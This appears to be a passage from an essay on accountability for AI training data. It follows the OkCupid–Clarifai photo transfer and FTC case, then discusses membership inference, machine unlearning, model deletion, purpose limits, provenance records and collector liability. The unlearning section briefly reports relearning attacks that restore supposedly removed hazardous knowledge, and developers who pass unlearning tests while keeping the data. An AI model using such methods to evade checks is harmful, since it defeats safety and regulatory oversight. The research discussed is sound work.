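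Nissenbaum described other barriers to accountability. Companies can present harmful errors as inevitable bugs, blame the computer, or claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability in the terms of service. Statistical models make the first excuse more plausible because even good ones make mistakes. A police force that arrests the wrong man after a false face match can truthfully point this out without explaining why its officers didn't check the match.

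It can still be possible to find out who did what when many people are involved. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms through reused models as a technical challenge that people can address. Tracing is much easier if each company records what it received and passed on. When the dating site OkCupid gave its users' photos to the image recognition company Clarifai, the two companies did not even sign a contract.

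### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, Clarifai's founder, emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for photos, writing that the site must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data" (quoted in Reuters, *AI company deleted OkCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026). Clarifai had no business relationship with OkCupid, but OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai.

The FTC, which also brought the case over the Ever photo app, alleges in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* that OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with demographic and location data. It alleges that OkCupid's president and chief technology officer were directly involved, that Clarifai paid nothing and did no work for the data, and that OkCupid set no limits on its use. OkCupid's privacy policy said it would share personal information only with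 service providers, business partners and related companies, when the law required it, or after giving users a chance to opt out. According to the complaint, none of these exceptions covered Clarifai, and OkCupid did not tell its users.

Two months after the transfer, the FTC demanded information from OkCupid in an unrelated investigation. OkCupid answered that it had not shared users' personal information with outsiders unless it was aggregated or anonymised, according to *Federal Trade Commission v. Match Group, Inc.* (2023), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on a later dispute. The FTC closed that investigation in 2015.

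In July 2019 the *New York Times* reported that Clarifai had built a face database from OkCupid photos. An OkCupid spokeswoman told the paper that Clarifai had contacted the company in 2014 about collaborating, but that OkCupid "did not enter into any commercial agreement". This is consistent with the FTC's account, in which OkCupid gave the photos away without any agreement. When users asked, OkCupid told them it was false to imply that it had released their information to Clarifai. Yet by the end of July its owner, Match Group, had written to Clarifai demanding that it destroy any profile images it had copied and any works derived from them.

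The FTC opened a new investigation and demanded documents in March 2020. Match withheld many of them as legally privileged, and in May 2022 the FTC went to court over 136 of them. Match argued that OkCupid's users knew their profiles were public and that others could collect the information. This is a weak defence of the transfer, because users who let other daters see their profiles have not agreed to the site handing over everyone's photos and locations in bulk, and OkCupid had promised not to do this.

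The FTC eventually enforced its demand for information, and the two sides settled in March 2026. Under the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas may not misrepresent how they collect, use or share personal information. The order lasts 20 years. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and they paid nothing, because the FTC had no authority to fine them for this kind of violation. They also don't have to notify the people whose photos Clarifai received.

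The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Its case was about deception, and OkCupid had made the promises to users. On 7 April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models it had trained on the photos and had never shared the data with anyone else. It did not answer when Reuters asked how many models there had been or how long they had been in use. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that it is also not known whether the models survive elsewhere through licensing or in models derived from them.

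Jordan Stein, an Illinois resident who joined OkCupid in 2013 and uploaded about five photos, sued Clarifai under the state's biometric privacy law on behalf of herself and other users. In March 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the case, *Stein v. Clarifai, Inc.*, without deciding whether Clarifai had broken that law.

The judge dismissed Stein's suit against Clarifai for lack of personal jurisdiction. A court can usually hear this kind of claim against an out-of-state company only if the company aimed the relevant conduct at the state. Clarifai was based in New York and said that it did not train its technology in Illinois or know where the people in the photos lived. Two Illinois customers had used its demographic model, which recognises people's traits in pictures, up to 58 times. At $1.20 per thousand uses, Clarifai had earned about seven cents,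 which the judge thought was far too little to show that it was targeting the state. The dismissal left Stein free to sue elsewhere, and Bloomberg Law's *Clarifai Accused of Scraping Biometric Data from OKCupid Photos* (2022) reports that she filed a new suit in Delaware a year later.

By Bovens's definition, OkCupid was accountable only for breaking a promise. More than a decade later, a regulator made it explain itself, and the consequence was an order not to mislead people again. If OkCupid had written a vaguer privacy policy, it might have given away the same photos without deceiving anyone. Clarifai had the models but never had to explain publicly what they did or who bought them.

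Clarifai's silence also leaves open whether the OkCupid photos played any part in its work on Project Maven. No public evidence shows that they did, and there may be no connection, since finding objects in drone video does not require face recognition. Zeiler wrote in *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018) that Clarifai was using the "same widely-available version" of its technology that any business could use, but he did not discuss what data had trained it. Clarifai is best placed to settle the question. Similarly, Vantor could say whether the model it plans to deploy was trained on Pokémon Go players' scans, but it has declined to do so.

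### Proving that data trained a model

If a company won't disclose its training data, outsiders can look for traces of it in the model. In a *membership inference* test, they check whether the model performs better on a particular example than on similar examples it wasn't trained on.

As an invented example, suppose such a test flags 10% of the photos that trained a model and 1% of other photos, and that the model was trained on 3 million of 300 million candidate photos. The test would flag 300,000 training photos and almost 3 million others. A flagged photo would have only about a 9% chance of being in the training set, so one dater could prove very little about her own picture.

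A thousand daters might do better together. If the test flagged about 100 of their photos and only about 10 of a thousand similar photos from another site, chance would be very unlikely to produce that difference. They would still need good comparison photos and access to the model, which an army or a police force is unlikely to give them.

A regulator that wants a model destroyed should first find out who received it and what it was used for. Nobody can test a model after the company has deleted it, so the regulator may otherwise lose the best evidence of both.

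### Taking one person's data out

Removing a contribution is also hard, and the toy model of delivery times shows why. One driver's trip of 5 kilometres in 20 minutes moved the model's weight from 2 to 2.5. If another driver then takes 12 minutes to go 4 kilometres, the same training rule moves the weight to 2.58.

If the first driver asks the company to remove her trip, it could subtract the 0.5 that her trip added, which leaves a weight of 2.08. But without her trip, the second trip would have moved the weight from 2 to 2.16. The second trip had a smaller effect because hers had already improved the model's predictions. To get the correct weight, the company has to run the training again without her trip.

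Retraining from scratch is the most certain way to remove someone's data from a model, and it is often called the "gold standard". It is usually too expensive for a very large model (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*), so researchers in *machine unlearning* look for cheaper ways to get a similar result.

One approach is to arrange training so that less of it has to be repeated when someone's data is removed. A developer might divide its data into 100 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. If one person's data is all in one part, removing it means retraining one model. But if 100 people ask for their data to be removed and each person's data is in a randomly chosen part, the developer will have to retrain about 63 of the 100 models. Many small models also tend to perform worse than one large model trained on everything.

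*Approximate unlearning* adjusts an existing model's weights so that it resembles one never trained on the data. Bogen and colleagues point out that these methods offer at best a probabilistic guarantee, and that nearly all the methods with mathematical proofs were developed for models that sort things into categories, not for models that generate text or images.

Attempts to remove knowledge from language models have had poor results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites 2024 experiments by Deeb and Roger in which a little further training restored more than 88% of the knowledge that models had supposedly lost. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes attacks on models that had unlearned material covered by WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The researchers who carried out those attacks concluded that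 unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does. Anyone who can download a model's weights may therefore be able to recover what its developer claims to have removed.

Even perfect removal of training data would not do what many people want. Bogen and colleagues say that a developer can remove particular pieces of training data but can't remove a general ability the same way, such as describing how to make a toxic molecule. If the programmer got her coding sessions removed, the model could still find software flaws because it also learned from everyone else's sessions.

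With face recognition, a person may not care much whether their photos were used to train the model. If Maria asks a company to forget her, and it deletes her photos and retrains the model, the model can still recognise her, because face recognition works on people who were never in the training data. In *Damnatio Memoriae*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) therefore try what they call adversarial forgetting. They deliberately make a model worse at recognising chosen people while trying to leave its performance on everyone else unchanged.

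Face recognition normally gives two photos of Maria similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a face. Öztürk and colleagues train the model further so that the embedding of each of her photos moves towards its own target, nearly at right angles to the targets for her other photos. The system then treats two pictures of her as pictures of different people. Their best method made the chosen people almost unidentifiable when at least one of the two photos had been used in the extra training, so the result gives less assurance about two new pictures from street cameras.

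To forget Maria in this way, the company needs photos that it knows are hers, which is awkward to ask of someone who wants it to have none. *CURE* (2025) still needs the photos, but it tries to avoid the need for identity labels, which large face collections often lack, by grouping similar faces automatically.

A regulator would also have to check that the unlearning had happened. Öztürk and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest developer can pass existing unlearning tests while keeping the relevant information.

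*Model deletion* avoids most of these difficulties by destroying the whole model, as the FTC required of the photo app company Everalbum. This removes everyone's contribution to that model and takes away something the company gained from the data. Bogen and colleagues think it would be extreme to delete a model because one person asked, since thousands of other people's data may have trained it too. Deletion is easier to justify when the company obtained a whole collection wrongly.

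Deleting a model doesn't remove copies that customers have downloaded, or newer models that learned from its outputs. Deletion can also come too late to be much of a penalty. Clarifai certified its deletion more than eleven years after it got the OkCupid photos, and few recognition models stay competitive for that long.

### Limits on use that travel with data and models

OkCupid could have made Clarifai sign a contract that banned military use of the photos, banned passing them on, and applied the same limits to any model trained on them. The contract could also have required every later recipient to accept those terms. It would have cost OkCupid almost nothing and given someone the right to sue if Clarifai broke the terms.

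But that someone would have been OkCupid, not its users, and a company can waive its own terms. Meta used to forbid military use of its Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. In 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on one of them anyway. Meta called this unauthorised but could not recall the weights. Within days it announced that it was making Llama available to American defence agencies.

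A law could set limits that companies can't waive. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose extending purpose limitation, a principle of European data protection law, from personal data to trained models. Developers would have to specify what a model is for, and the law would restrict other uses. If a hospital trained a model on volunteers' voices to detect depression, for example, an employer could not use it to screen job applicants. The limit would stay with the model even if the model counted as anonymous, which would close a gap in existing rules.

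The main objection is that general-purpose models don't have a specific purpose. The limit would rule out nothing if a developer could declare that a chatbot is for "helping people with tasks", and would rule out many uses that people value if the developer had to list the tasks. Lawmakers could instead ban particular uses of general models, such as identifying people at protests. Anthropic was declared a supply-chain risk for insisting on similar limits in its dealings with the Pentagon. A legal ban would protect a developer from that kind of pressure only if it also bound armed forces, which governments tend to exempt. The EU's AI Act, for instance, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

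Purpose limits are most promising for narrow models, such as those that recognise faces or work out a camera's position, because we can say what they are for. Selling one to an army would be a clear change of purpose.

### Records of where data and models went

A *provenance record* would list where each dataset came from, on what terms, which models it helped to train and who received those models. With such a record, Clarifai could quickly have found out how many models it had to delete, how long it had used them, and whether any had gone to the Pentagon.

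The main objection is that a company with something to hide would be writing its own record. In the FTC's first investigation of OkCupid, the company's answer did not mention the transfer, though the FTC's demand came only two months after it. One partial solution is for a developer to give an auditor a *hash* of each dataset before training, which is a short code computed from the data that would change if even one photo were altered. The auditor could then tell if the developer had later swapped the dataset for a more respectable one. The hash would not reveal a dataset that the developer had never declared, so auditors would also need to inspect the training systems, and false records would have to carry real penalties.

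Records alone also don't make anyone accountable, as Cooper and colleagues point out about documentation standards in general. Somebody has to be entitled to see the records and able to act on them. A regulator could see the full record in confidence, which would address most worries about trade secrets. A contributor would need much less, perhaps only a list of the kinds of customer that had received models trained on data like hers.

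### Liability for the company that collected the data

Cofone's *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy* argues that privacy law mostly holds companies accountable for breaking their own promises or failing to follow set procedures. It often doesn't cover harms that arise later from what others infer from the data or do with it. Cofone contrasts this with driving, where a driver who keeps to the speed limit can still be liable for negligence if she injures someone, because no set of traffic rules can anticipate every danger. He wants similar principles for data and AI. Under such a principle, a collector that gave away millions of face photos without restrictions might be negligent even if its privacy policy allowed the transfer.

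The main objection to suing collectors is that causation is hard to prove. Someone suing over a misused model would have to show that the collector's data helped to train it and made a difference to the harm. Usually neither can be shown, because training data is so hard to trace. It may also be unfair to hold a collector liable for a crime that a stranger commits years later. A hospital that could face unlimited claims of this kind might stop sharing data even for useful medical research.

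Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by imposing liability for the careless transfer instead of the eventual misuse. The Illinois biometric law, with its fixed damages of $1,000, already works similarly. If Stein's five photos were typical, the nearly three million OkCupid photos came from about 600,000 people. At $1,000 each, a national law of this kind would have exposed OkCupid to claims of about $600 million. That figure is only a rough illustration, but a small fraction of it would have given OkCupid good reason to write a contract or refuse Zeiler's request.

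A rule that covered only data transfers would favour companies such as Google and Meta, which can collect data and train models on it without sending it to anyone else. Everalbum, too, sold face recognition technology to businesses without giving them its customers' photos. To treat companies equally, the law would have to cover repurposing data within a company as well as transferring it to another.
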